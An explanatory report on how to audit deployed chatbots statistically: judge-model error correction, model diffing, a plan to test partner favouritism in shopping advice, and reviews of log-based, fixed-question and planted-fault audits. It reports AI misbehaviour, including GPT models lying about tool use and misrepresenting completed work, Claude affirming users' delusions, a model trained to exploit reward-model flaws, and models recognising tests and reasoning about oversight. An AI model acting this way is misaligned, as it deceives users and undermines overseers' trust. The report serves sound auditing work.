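Few auditors can afford to pay people to read 29,400 cover letters, so they use a judge model. The labeller, human or model, should see the outputs in random order, with nothing to indicate which group they belong to. This is difficult because formatting can give the group away. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found tables in 0.7% of one version's answers and 13.9% of the other's. A human labeller who noticed this could often guess which version had written an answer. It also seems wise to use a judge from a different company than the one that made the audited model,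 since models tend to rate their own writing highly.

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean outputs that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged rate mixes real cases with false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

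true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 120 outputs in 10,000, or 1.2%, and has a sensitivity of 0.80. The corrected rate depends enormously on the specificity.

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1.50% |
| 0.995 | 0.88% |
| 0.990 | 0.25% |
| 0.988 | 0% |
| 0.985 | −0.38% |

With a specificity of 0.990, about 25 of the 10,000 outputs are real cases. With 0.988, there are none, and all 120 flags are false alarms. A negative rate is impossible, so if the formula gives one, either the count of flags is unusually low by chance or the measured specificity is wrong.

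Auditors estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity by having people label some outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval for the corrected rate that allows for chance in both the main sample and this human-labelled set. In the example with 10,000 outputs, suppose people labelled 1,000 clean outputs and 100 bad ones, and found a specificity of 0.990 and a sensitivity of 0.80. The interval for the true rate would then run from zero to about 1%. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the 1,000 clean outputs, so having the judge label another million outputs would barely narrow the interval. Measuring the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would require people to label about 38,000 clean outputs, which is more work than having them read the original 10,000.

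Researchers can sometimes get clean examples more easily by using older text. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), which estimates how many scientific papers AI has written, ran its detectors on papers from 2020 to 2022. Those papers predate the ChatGPT era, so the researchers could treat every paper flagged as AI-written as a false alarm. Similarly, an auditor checking for hidden advertising could run the judge on answers a chatbot gave before it had any advertisers. This works only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on old and new text.

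That assumption can fail when an audit compares two models, because a judge may find one model's answers harder to label. Suppose the true rate of a fault falls from 1.2% in the old version to 1.0% in the new one. The judge catches 80% of faulty answers from both versions, but the new version's longer answers lower the judge's specificity from 0.990 to 0.985. An auditor who measured specificity only on the old version would calculate that the rate had risen from 1.2% to 1.6%.

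*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. Judge models marked two small models' answers to biology questions. Correcting the results with one set of error rates for both models made the more accurate model appear less accurate, and the interval for the difference between them excluded the true value. One judge had a combined score (sensitivity + specificity − 1) of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, where 0 is no better than guessing. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately on each model's answers before trusting a shared correction.

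### Why people have to check rare cases

When a behaviour is rare, almost all outputs are clean, so even a small error rate on clean outputs produces many false alarms. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flags are wrong. Missed cases matter less, because a judge that misses a tenth of the violations lowers the count by only a tenth. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their judge's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms.

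Many judges do far worse than that. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that check whether the references in a paper exist. If 2% of references were invented, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would actually exist. In an example from Srivastav and colleagues, GPT-4.1 catches 99% of cases of excessive caution but also flags 24% of clean outputs. They say that 98% of its flags would be wrong if the behaviour occurred in 5% of outputs, but their example has five real cases in 1,000, which is 0.5%. At 5%, about 82% of the flags would be wrong, which is still far too many to rely on the flags alone.

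A judge's mistakes may be impossible to see in its results. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a model that read British police logs for signs that someone was vulnerable. It flagged vulnerability far too readily, but its answers were fluent and confident, so a user would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The researchers discovered the scale of the over-flagging when a person reviewed a large sample, and they used that review to correct the totals. Only one person reviewed the sample, so nobody checked how often a second reader would have disagreed.

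In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), a model searched for posts in which AI agents had revealed personal details about their owners. People checked 600 of the flagged posts and found that 463 (77.2%) did reveal such details. The model's more confident flags were right more often, so the researchers used only those in their main analysis. They also checked some posts the model had not flagged, which is the only way to find out what it missed.

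Human checking of this kind helps a great deal in the example with 120 flags. People could read all 120 flagged outputs and a random 1,000 of the 9,880 that the judge passed. If the flags were all false alarms, the readers would find that out in an afternoon. If the true rate is 0.25%, they should find about 20 real cases among the flags. Suppose they find none in the other 1,000. By the rule of three, the judge could have missed up to about 30 cases. Allowing for chance in the 20 as well, the true rate is between roughly 0.1% and 0.6%. This interval excludes zero, and it takes about as much reading as labelling 1,100 outputs to measure the judge.

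Measuring the judge's sensitivity is harder. If 0.25% of outputs contain manipulation, somebody would have to read about 40,000 outputs to find 100 real cases to test the judge on. Researchers often create examples instead, but invented manipulation may be more obvious than the real kind, which would make the judge seem more sensitive than it is.

### Looking for oddities nobody has defined

Auditors can't count a behaviour that nobody has thought of. For example, no sensible audit plan would have included ChatGPT's references to goblins before a researcher at OpenAI happened to notice them.

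Judge models perform poorly when asked to look for anything suspicious. Srivastav and colleagues tested judges on clean outputs and on outputs that contained deliberate and fairly blatant manipulation. When the instructions described the type of manipulation, OpenAI's o3 missed 22% of the cases, and Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged 15% of the clean outputs. With only a general description, o3 missed 52%, and Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged 66% of the clean outputs. Newer models may do better, but an instruction to look for anything "suspicious" would still be vague.

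Comparing two models is more promising, because the judge only has to describe how their outputs differ. Kempf and colleagues gave the same 1,000 real user prompts to two models and had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "this version uses more tables". A judge then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

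A pattern found in one set of answers needs to be tested on answers to new prompts. Anyone who searches a large body of text hard enough will find a pattern that is due to chance, and testing it on the same text will seem to confirm it. An auditor can avoid this by randomly splitting the prompts in half, searching the answers to one half freely, and using the other half only to test what turned up. All the answers to one prompt should go in the same half because they resemble each other.

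Testing many hypotheses can also produce false alarms, which was a concern with CrowdStrike's 121 versions of DeepSeek-R1's instructions. If an auditor tests 200 features and nothing has really changed, about ten will pass at the usual 5% level by chance. A strict remedy is to divide 5% by 200 and accept only results with a p-value below 0.00025, but this misses many real changes. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. The auditor ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. Under standard assumptions, at most 5% of the accepted differences will be false on average.

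Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) combine all of this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the two models being compared and proposes a difference between them. Another sees the proposed difference and a single new answer, without being told which model wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits each side of the difference. The difference counts as real if those scores separate the two models better than chance after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

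They first tested the method on differences they had planted by instructing one copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personas. It identified the persona in every run. It also confirmed few differences when there were few to find. In a test on a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 differences proposed from questions about values and personality passed. On prompts that asked the model to complete factual statements, about 10 of 50 proposed differences passed. The altered model left more blanks and made more mistakes on these prompts.

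The method also found changes in behavior that nobody would have put on a checklist. After the team edited ten facts in a model, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model tended to bring Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union into unrelated answers, and it described entertainers as political figures. A conventional test that looked only at "yes" or "no" answers had shown almost no change.

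Even when a difference passes the test, it is still necessary to count how often it appears in the answers. The descriptions often combine several claims, and passing shows only that the claims together help to tell the models apart. Kempf and colleagues got their figures for tables, 0.7% and 13.9%, by searching the answers for table formatting after the comparison had drawn attention to it.

Open-ended comparison can also miss faults. Kempf and colleagues also examined a model trained to assume its user was a woman. The comparison showed that the altered model gave shorter and worse answers, but it did not detect the assumption. Few of the prompts gave the model an opportunity to reveal it, and even on those it rarely did. Comparison also cannot detect a fault that both models share. If every version of a chatbot has softened women's letters, comparing the latest two will not reveal the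 problem.

Researchers can also compare the models' internal workings. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents its method for doing this as a way to uncover "unknown unknowns" and says that researchers must then rigorously validate any discovery.

### A plan for testing product advice

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether ChatGPT's product advice favours OpenAI's business partners. The audit could test OpenAI's public statements. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the company described its product results as "organic and unsponsored, ranked purely on relevance to the user". OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* promises that advertisements do not influence answers. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reports OpenAI's statement that partnerships don't influence the results, and lists Target,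 Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair among the retailers that have connected to ChatGPT's shopping system.

An auditor should test whether ChatGPT recommends a shop more often after the shop becomes a partner. Counting how often it mentions those seven shops would show very little, because they are among the best-known retailers in the United States and an impartial adviser would mention them often too. The comparison requires data from before the partnership, so the auditor should start collecting answers every month now and wait for the next announcement.

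The auditor could count the answers in which shop X is the first shop named or linked to as a place to buy the product. A simple program can search for the shop's name and web address, which avoids most of a judge model's errors. People should still check a few hundred answers, in case some name the shop only to warn against it. The auditor should record labelled advertisements separately, because the promise concerns the answer itself. The auditor should also record the results of any outside tools the chatbot uses. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies tools that serve advertisements to AI agents, and such an advertisement could affect the answer without appearing as one.

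The population would be shopping questions from people in the United States who use the free website, limited to goods that shop X sells. Testing through the API, the programmers' connection, would be easier but might give the wrong answer. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT's website and its API moments apart, the two shared on average only 12.0% of the websites they cited. They used a fresh browser session for each question, so earlier conversations couldn't affect the answer, and sent every request from the same country. Their questions came from a set of 2,528 written by real users. This audit would need a larger set, because some of those questions concern software or services and many of the rest won't involve anything that shop X sells.

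Each month, the auditor would put 4,000 different questions, in random order, to both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Gemini is there because a shop's popularity can change for reasons that have nothing to do with OpenAI, such as a big sale. Suppose the shares of answers naming shop X first came out like this:

| | Before the partnership | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10% | 13% | +3 points |
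| Gemini | 10% | 11% | +1 point |

The extra rise in ChatGPT is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 3.9 points if the answers are independent. That would be some evidence that the partnership had an effect, though possibly a tiny one. If the auditor had followed 20 new partners and reported the one with the largest rise, it would be hardly any evidence without a correction for multiple tests. The comparison would also fail if Google made a deal with the same shop at about the same time.

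Before collecting any outputs, the auditor should publish the questions, the definition of a recommendation and the planned calculation. Otherwise the auditor might be tempted to try several definitions, such as the first shop named, any shop named or the shop with the most links, and report whichever gave the most interesting result.

The auditor should also check that the method can detect favouritism when it exists. To do this, the auditor could give a test model instructions that gently suggest favouring a sponsor in a small, known share of conversations. Many models will follow such a suggestion. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, after a similar nudge, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. If the method usually misses a planted shift of 4 points, finding no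 favouritism in ChatGPT would be only weak evidence that there is none.

Even a clear rise might not be favouritism. OpenAI tells merchants that supplying detailed product data improves ranking and relevance, according to TechInformed, so a new partner could appear more often just because ChatGPT has better information about its prices and stock. To check, the auditor could describe two equally good offers in the prompt, swap the shops' names, and see whether ChatGPT chooses shop X more often than it did before the partnership. If it doesn't, better data is the more likely explanation. OpenAI could run a more decisive test by keeping the product data the same and removing anything that identifies the shop as a partner.

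A shopper may care less about the reason for a recommendation than about the price. For each recommendation, the auditor could also record the product's price at shop X and the lowest price for the same product elsewhere. If partners' offers are usually the cheapest, recommending them more often does shoppers little harm.

If ChatGPT and Gemini changed by the same amount, the interval would extend about 1.9 points in either direction. That would rule out a large effect but not a one-point shift. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025. If the same share held for the 2.5 billion messages ChatGPT handled each day that year, a one-point shift could affect up to 500,000 answers a day.

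## What existing audits have found and who can run them

Anyone with enough patience could test ChatGPT's shopping advice from the outside. Other audits need data that usually only the developer has, such as user conversations or training data. Existing audits fall into four main kinds.

| Kind of audit | What it can measure | Who can run it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A study of the developer's own logs | How often a behaviour occurs in real use | The developer | The developer chooses what to count and what to publish |
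| A fixed set of questions | Differences between chatbots, languages or dates | Anyone | The questions may not resemble what most people ask |
| A study of public or donated conversations | Rough rates on realistic requests | Anyone who can send requests to the model | The contributors may be unlike other users |
| A search for a deliberately planted fault | Whether the auditors' methods work | Anyone who can train a model | Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones |

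### A week of Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with Claude's, or lead them to hand over important personal decisions. They called this "disempowerment potential" because they could usually see only the conversation, not what the user did next.

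A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the potential for each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For false beliefs, "severe" included confirming a user's delusions.

The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this problem. In many of the cases found, the user suggested, for example, that relatives or the police were plotting against them, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on its answer. These users would be unlikely to post such a conversation as an example of a chatbot misbehaving, because they thought Claude was right.

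The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms. The rate was under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A programmer who has used Claude every day for a year may therefore never have had such a conversation.

The severe rate is not reliable to two significant figures. On a set of conversations that people had also rated, more than 95% of the judge model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but a moderate case rated as severe also counts as within one level. If the process wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two-thirds of the cases rated severe would be false alarms. The first filter also missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would lower the measured rate.

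The researchers found one type of error by reading summaries of what the judge had flagged. They had asked the judge to flag users who treated Claude as an authority, but it also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master".

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user had acted in a way they seemed to regret, for instance by sending an ex-partner a message that Claude had written. They found no cases of a user clearly taking on a moral judgement that wasn't their own. They warn against finding this reassuring, since their method could detect such a case only if the user returned to the same conversation and said so.

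The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations that led to regretted actions had a share well below average. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, but a developer relying on these ratings would probably learn about the regretted actions and miss the false beliefs.

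### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried to measure a model's misbehaviour before release. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations and replaced a reply by the old model with one written by the new model. A judge model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same judge on real conversations with the new model to see how accurately the earlier results had predicted its behaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series.

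Over that period the researchers knew of only one significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT, which they call "calculator hacking". GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that this was the most frequent misaligned behaviour the company recorded in any of the models. Users don't see this happen, and those who get the right answer have little reason to check whether the search was real.

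The summary also says that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release". But the researchers ran the test on GPT-5.1 retrospectively, and the paper says that the audit *would have* caught it. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are a better test because the researchers finalised them before seeing the results. This table gives cases per 100,000 replies for five of the 20 behaviours.

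| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about its use of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Misrepresenting what work it had completed | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49 | 15 | 35 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 2 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The rate tripled, and OpenAI could have known this before the release. By the judge's count, GPT-5.4 lied about tools in about 1 in 480 replies, or about 2 million per billion.

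But the method also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear. Instead, it became three times as common, and its real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real ChatGPT, which they expect they can fix. Overall, their forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2, but they beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

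The researchers also searched about 700,000 replies from real GPT-5.4 conversations for types of misaligned behaviour that weren't on their list, and found none. If the search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, this rules out new types occurring more often than about once in 35,000 replies. A behaviour just below that rate would still occur almost 29,000 times in a billion replies. The search could also miss more frequent behaviour if each reply looks ordinary on its own.

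The data left out business customers, programmers using the API, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, and every conversation with an attached file. The sample would therefore have excluded the tenant's conversation about the forty-page lease, and any other in which someone uploaded a document to summarise.

### Asking every chatbot the same questions

Outsiders can't sample a company's logs, but they can test a chatbot by asking it questions. The largest such test on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages.

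Each broadcaster put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from audiences and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated fact from opinion, and whether they added commentary.

The audit found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the worst category, with significant problems in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, and the other three together in about 34%.

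Many of the sourcing errors are hard to notice. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini credited the broadcaster with a claim that came from a comedy segment. The link led to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. A reader who didn't click the link would have seen a claim credited to a respectable source.

Several features of the design could have raised the rates. The broadcasters told the chatbots to use the broadcasters' own material ("Use DW sources where possible"), which few ordinary users would do and which gives a chatbot more chances to get a source wrong. The journalists were also judging how a competitor for their audience had treated their own work. The study had no human comparison, so it doesn't show how often a journalist answering the same question in a few paragraphs would make a significant mistake.

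The BBC had run an earlier round on its own, and the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU used the free versions in the second round, unlike the first, so if those are weaker, the real improvement was larger.

A result like this goes out of date quickly. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, July 2026) cited the 45% figure more than a year after the broadcasters collected the answers. By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey were using chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

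A newer test, published in August 2026 by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had more favourable results. It used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the test put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the false premise. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. This is compatible with the EBU's findings, because a chatbot can reject a famous falsehood and still cite the wrong source for a death toll.

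Most fixed tests record a model's answers only once, but the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results, which cover 22 questions that staff marked by hand. None of the models repeated the central misinformation on the sensitive political questions, but some gave outdated figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Asking daily can show roughly when an answer changed, which helps determine whether an update caused the change. But Full Fact publishes its questions and model answers, so a developer could improve its score by fixing only those 22 answers.

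### Conversations that people have made public

An outside auditor who wants more realistic requests can use conversations that people have agreed to publish, such as those in the well-known WildChat collection. Its creators offered people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 if they agreed to the release of their anonymised transcripts.

That offer probably attracted people who wanted free access to the models and didn't mind strangers reading what they wrote. Somebody with a question about impotence or a confidential contract had good reason to go elsewhere. The conversations also used older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and people have since started giving chatbots much longer tasks that involve searching the web and running programs.

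Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

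With errors of that size, an auditor could tell a behaviour found in 1 in 500 replies from one found in 1 in 50,000, but probably couldn't tell that an update had made a behaviour 20% more common. OpenAI found that the predictions were worst for technical and agentic misbehaviour, where people's use of ChatGPT has changed most since WildChat was collected.

### Planting a fault for auditors to find

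None of these audits shows how many faults the auditors missed. In 2025, Anthropic researchers addressed this problem by creating a model with a fault they already knew about, as Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

During training, a *reward model* scores a language model's answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Marks and colleagues taught a language model about a list of supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then began to exploit other flaws on the list, which it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, regardless of what the user wanted.

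Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to investigate. Three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model requests and read its replies, and it didn't find the objective.

The fourth team had about as much access as most outsiders have to a commercial chatbot. But four teams is a small sample, and the one that failed might have succeeded with more time or better luck. The exercise was easier than a real investigation in one important way, because the training data contained documents describing the flaws that the model had learned to exploit. If a model picked up a habit by accident, its developer would be unlikely to find an explanation of it in the training data.

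### When models recognise a test

Another problem with tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI said in a March 2026 post that this has already influenced the results of tests for misalignment.

Williams and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-5.2 recognized when it was being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and used a monitor to search the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. The tests in the last column check for scheming.

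| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Reasoning about how the model is overseen | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% |

The first row shows only that GPT-5.2 *could* recognise a test when asked. This was often easy, since a request laid out like an exam question looks like a test to anyone. The other two rows are more worrying because they come from what the model wrote without being asked. If a model behaves well in a scheming test after considering that it might be a test, that is weak evidence about what it will do for a customer.

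Replayed conversations largely avoid making a model suspect that it is being tested, because real people wrote the requests. A future model might still learn to recognise a replay, or stop writing down its suspicions, and the monitor would then find no sign of them in its reasoning.

A test can mislead even when the model doesn't recognise it as a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4, the safety report published with the model in 2026, reports tests on requests chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. The tests on extremism found no failures in GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. In real conversations, however, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The test requests also came from real conversations, so the new failures probably happened on requests unlike those in the test. Across the GPT-5 series, these tests correctly predicted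 whether the rate of a kind of forbidden content would rise or fall in 7 of 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Tests using replayed conversations did so in 12 of 13.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the damage the audit is supposed to prevent. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the commands' results, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. At first, a judge model shown a real and a simulated session picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulator a copy of the original code and records of past commands, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

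### Who holds the conversations

The best evidence of how models ordinarily behave is in the developers' logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* explains that AI companies usually can't share user conversations with academics or safety organisations because they are private.

Privacy also limits what the developers can learn. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a system in which language models label the conversations, group similar ones and write summaries that leave out personal details. This protects a user who has confided in Claude about a divorce, but it makes false alarms harder to find, because the researchers could read conversations only with permission. They also noticed that the summaries weren't always accurate.

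Deleting old logs also protects users, but it makes comparisons with the past much harder. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had rated to find out whether the problems had grown over the previous year. Moderate and severe cases became more common in these conversations, especially from about June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have been partly responsible. But if better models made fewer ordinary mistakes for people to complain about, emotional conversations would make up a larger share of the rated ones even if they hadn't become more common overall. A random sample of all conversations from each month would have avoided this problem.

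Developers also have a conflict of interest. A company that finds its chatbot favouring business partners would lose money by fixing the problem and lose trust by publishing it, and it can avoid both losses by not checking for it. The two large studies of logs measured delusions, invented facts and misuse of tools, among other things, but neither measured whether the model favours the company's partners in its product advice. This doesn't mean either company was hiding something, but outsiders had no say in what the studies measured.

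Both studies contain unflattering results, and OpenAI's shows how a developer can make its own audit more credible. The researchers registered their forecasts publicly, and later disclosed that they had revised them after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. They also reported that they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which had made their method look better than it was. People outside OpenAI can check all of this against the registration, but they can't check the conversations.

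### What the law requires

Laws on AI incidents give outsiders little help with aggregate distortions. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the rules in force or due to take effect as of May 2026.

| Law | Who has to report | What they report | Who learns about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of the general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | National authorities or the EU's AI Office, with no duty to publish |
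| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | The state, with no duty to publish |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California | The state, with no duty to publish |

All three laws depend on somebody recognising an incident. A chatbot that softens women's cover letters slightly more often than men's has caused no catastrophe, breach or loss of control, so neither American law would require a report. The EU's definition is broader, but Mengesha and colleagues say it still excludes many harms most people would call serious. The reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine them.

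The EU also requires something closer to an audit. Providers of high-risk systems have to monitor them after release, and the code of practice for general-purpose models sets the same expectation for companies whose models pose systemic risks. They have to collect and analyse relevant data, but neither the law nor the code specifies a method, so a developer could monitor its chatbot conscientiously without comparing letters from women and men.

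Mengesha and colleagues say that no other jurisdiction requires reports of AI incidents, though China is arguably an exception. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts a 2023 Chinese regulation as such a requirement. The regulation makes AI services report illegal content to the government and give users a way to report problems. But the duty to report illegal content would mostly catch outputs that are objectionable on their own.

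Better incident reporting would help with some failures. Wei and Heim studied nine American industries and recommend collecting reports from many groups, as aviation does. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft get reported. But those collisions are easy to notice. If planes became 2% more likely to drift slightly left, a pilot couldn't report it, and someone would have to find it in the flight data.

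### Letting outsiders in

OpenAI says outside testers evaluate its models for major dangers such as help with biological weapons, review its methods, and have specialists try the models on tasks from their own fields. These checks are useful, but the public can't learn from them how often ChatGPT distorts ordinary answers. Full Fact says there is no independent, public-interest mechanism for systematically checking whether chatbots are accurate, transparent and consistent. It wants outside auditors to have access to AI companies' systems, and reports that the head of Microsoft AI has said there is now broad agreement on this.

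Outside audits raise a privacy problem, because people who told a chatbot about an illness didn't agree to let a university read the conversation. But an auditor may not need to read it if they write the definition of the behaviour and the judge model's instructions, and the developer applies them to its logs and returns only the counts. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions so that other companies can make the same measurements. For cases that people have to read, the developer could ask users for permission, although those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

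Developers can limit the cost of audits. Building a system to replay conversations is expensive, but OpenAI describes this as a one-time cost because it can reuse the system for each new model. Anthropic saved money by having a small model discard most of the irrelevant conversations first. Outsiders have far less to spend. Full Fact's staff marked answers to 22 questions, while OpenAI analysed 1.3 million conversations. Auditors have a reason to please developers who pay them, so a levy on the whole industry or public funding would be safer.

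Security is a stronger objection, because some audits need very sensitive material. The successful teams in Anthropic's exercise could examine the model itself and its training data. If a leading model were stolen, the thief could use it without any of the developer's safeguards. Logs from coding agents can contain customers' passwords and unpublished code. But an auditor could work on the developer's own computers and take away only the results, and many questions need less access. For example, to find out whether a chatbot has started favouring certain shops, an auditor needs only counts from the logs.

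Companies may also share less if an auditor's findings can lead to a fine. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn from its mistakes and punish those responsible, because people hide mistakes when they expect punishment. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. A regulator could, for example, require every large developer to publish a few standard rates and leave more exploratory audits confidential.

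If the developer shares only counts, the auditor has to trust that it ran the right instructions on the right conversations. One way to check is to add known cases. The auditor could use ordinary accounts to hold 200 conversations in which the chatbot is told to recommend a particular shop, without telling the developer which accounts it used. If the developer's count for that shop includes only 20 of these conversations, either the judge is missing most cases or the sample isn't what the developer said it was.
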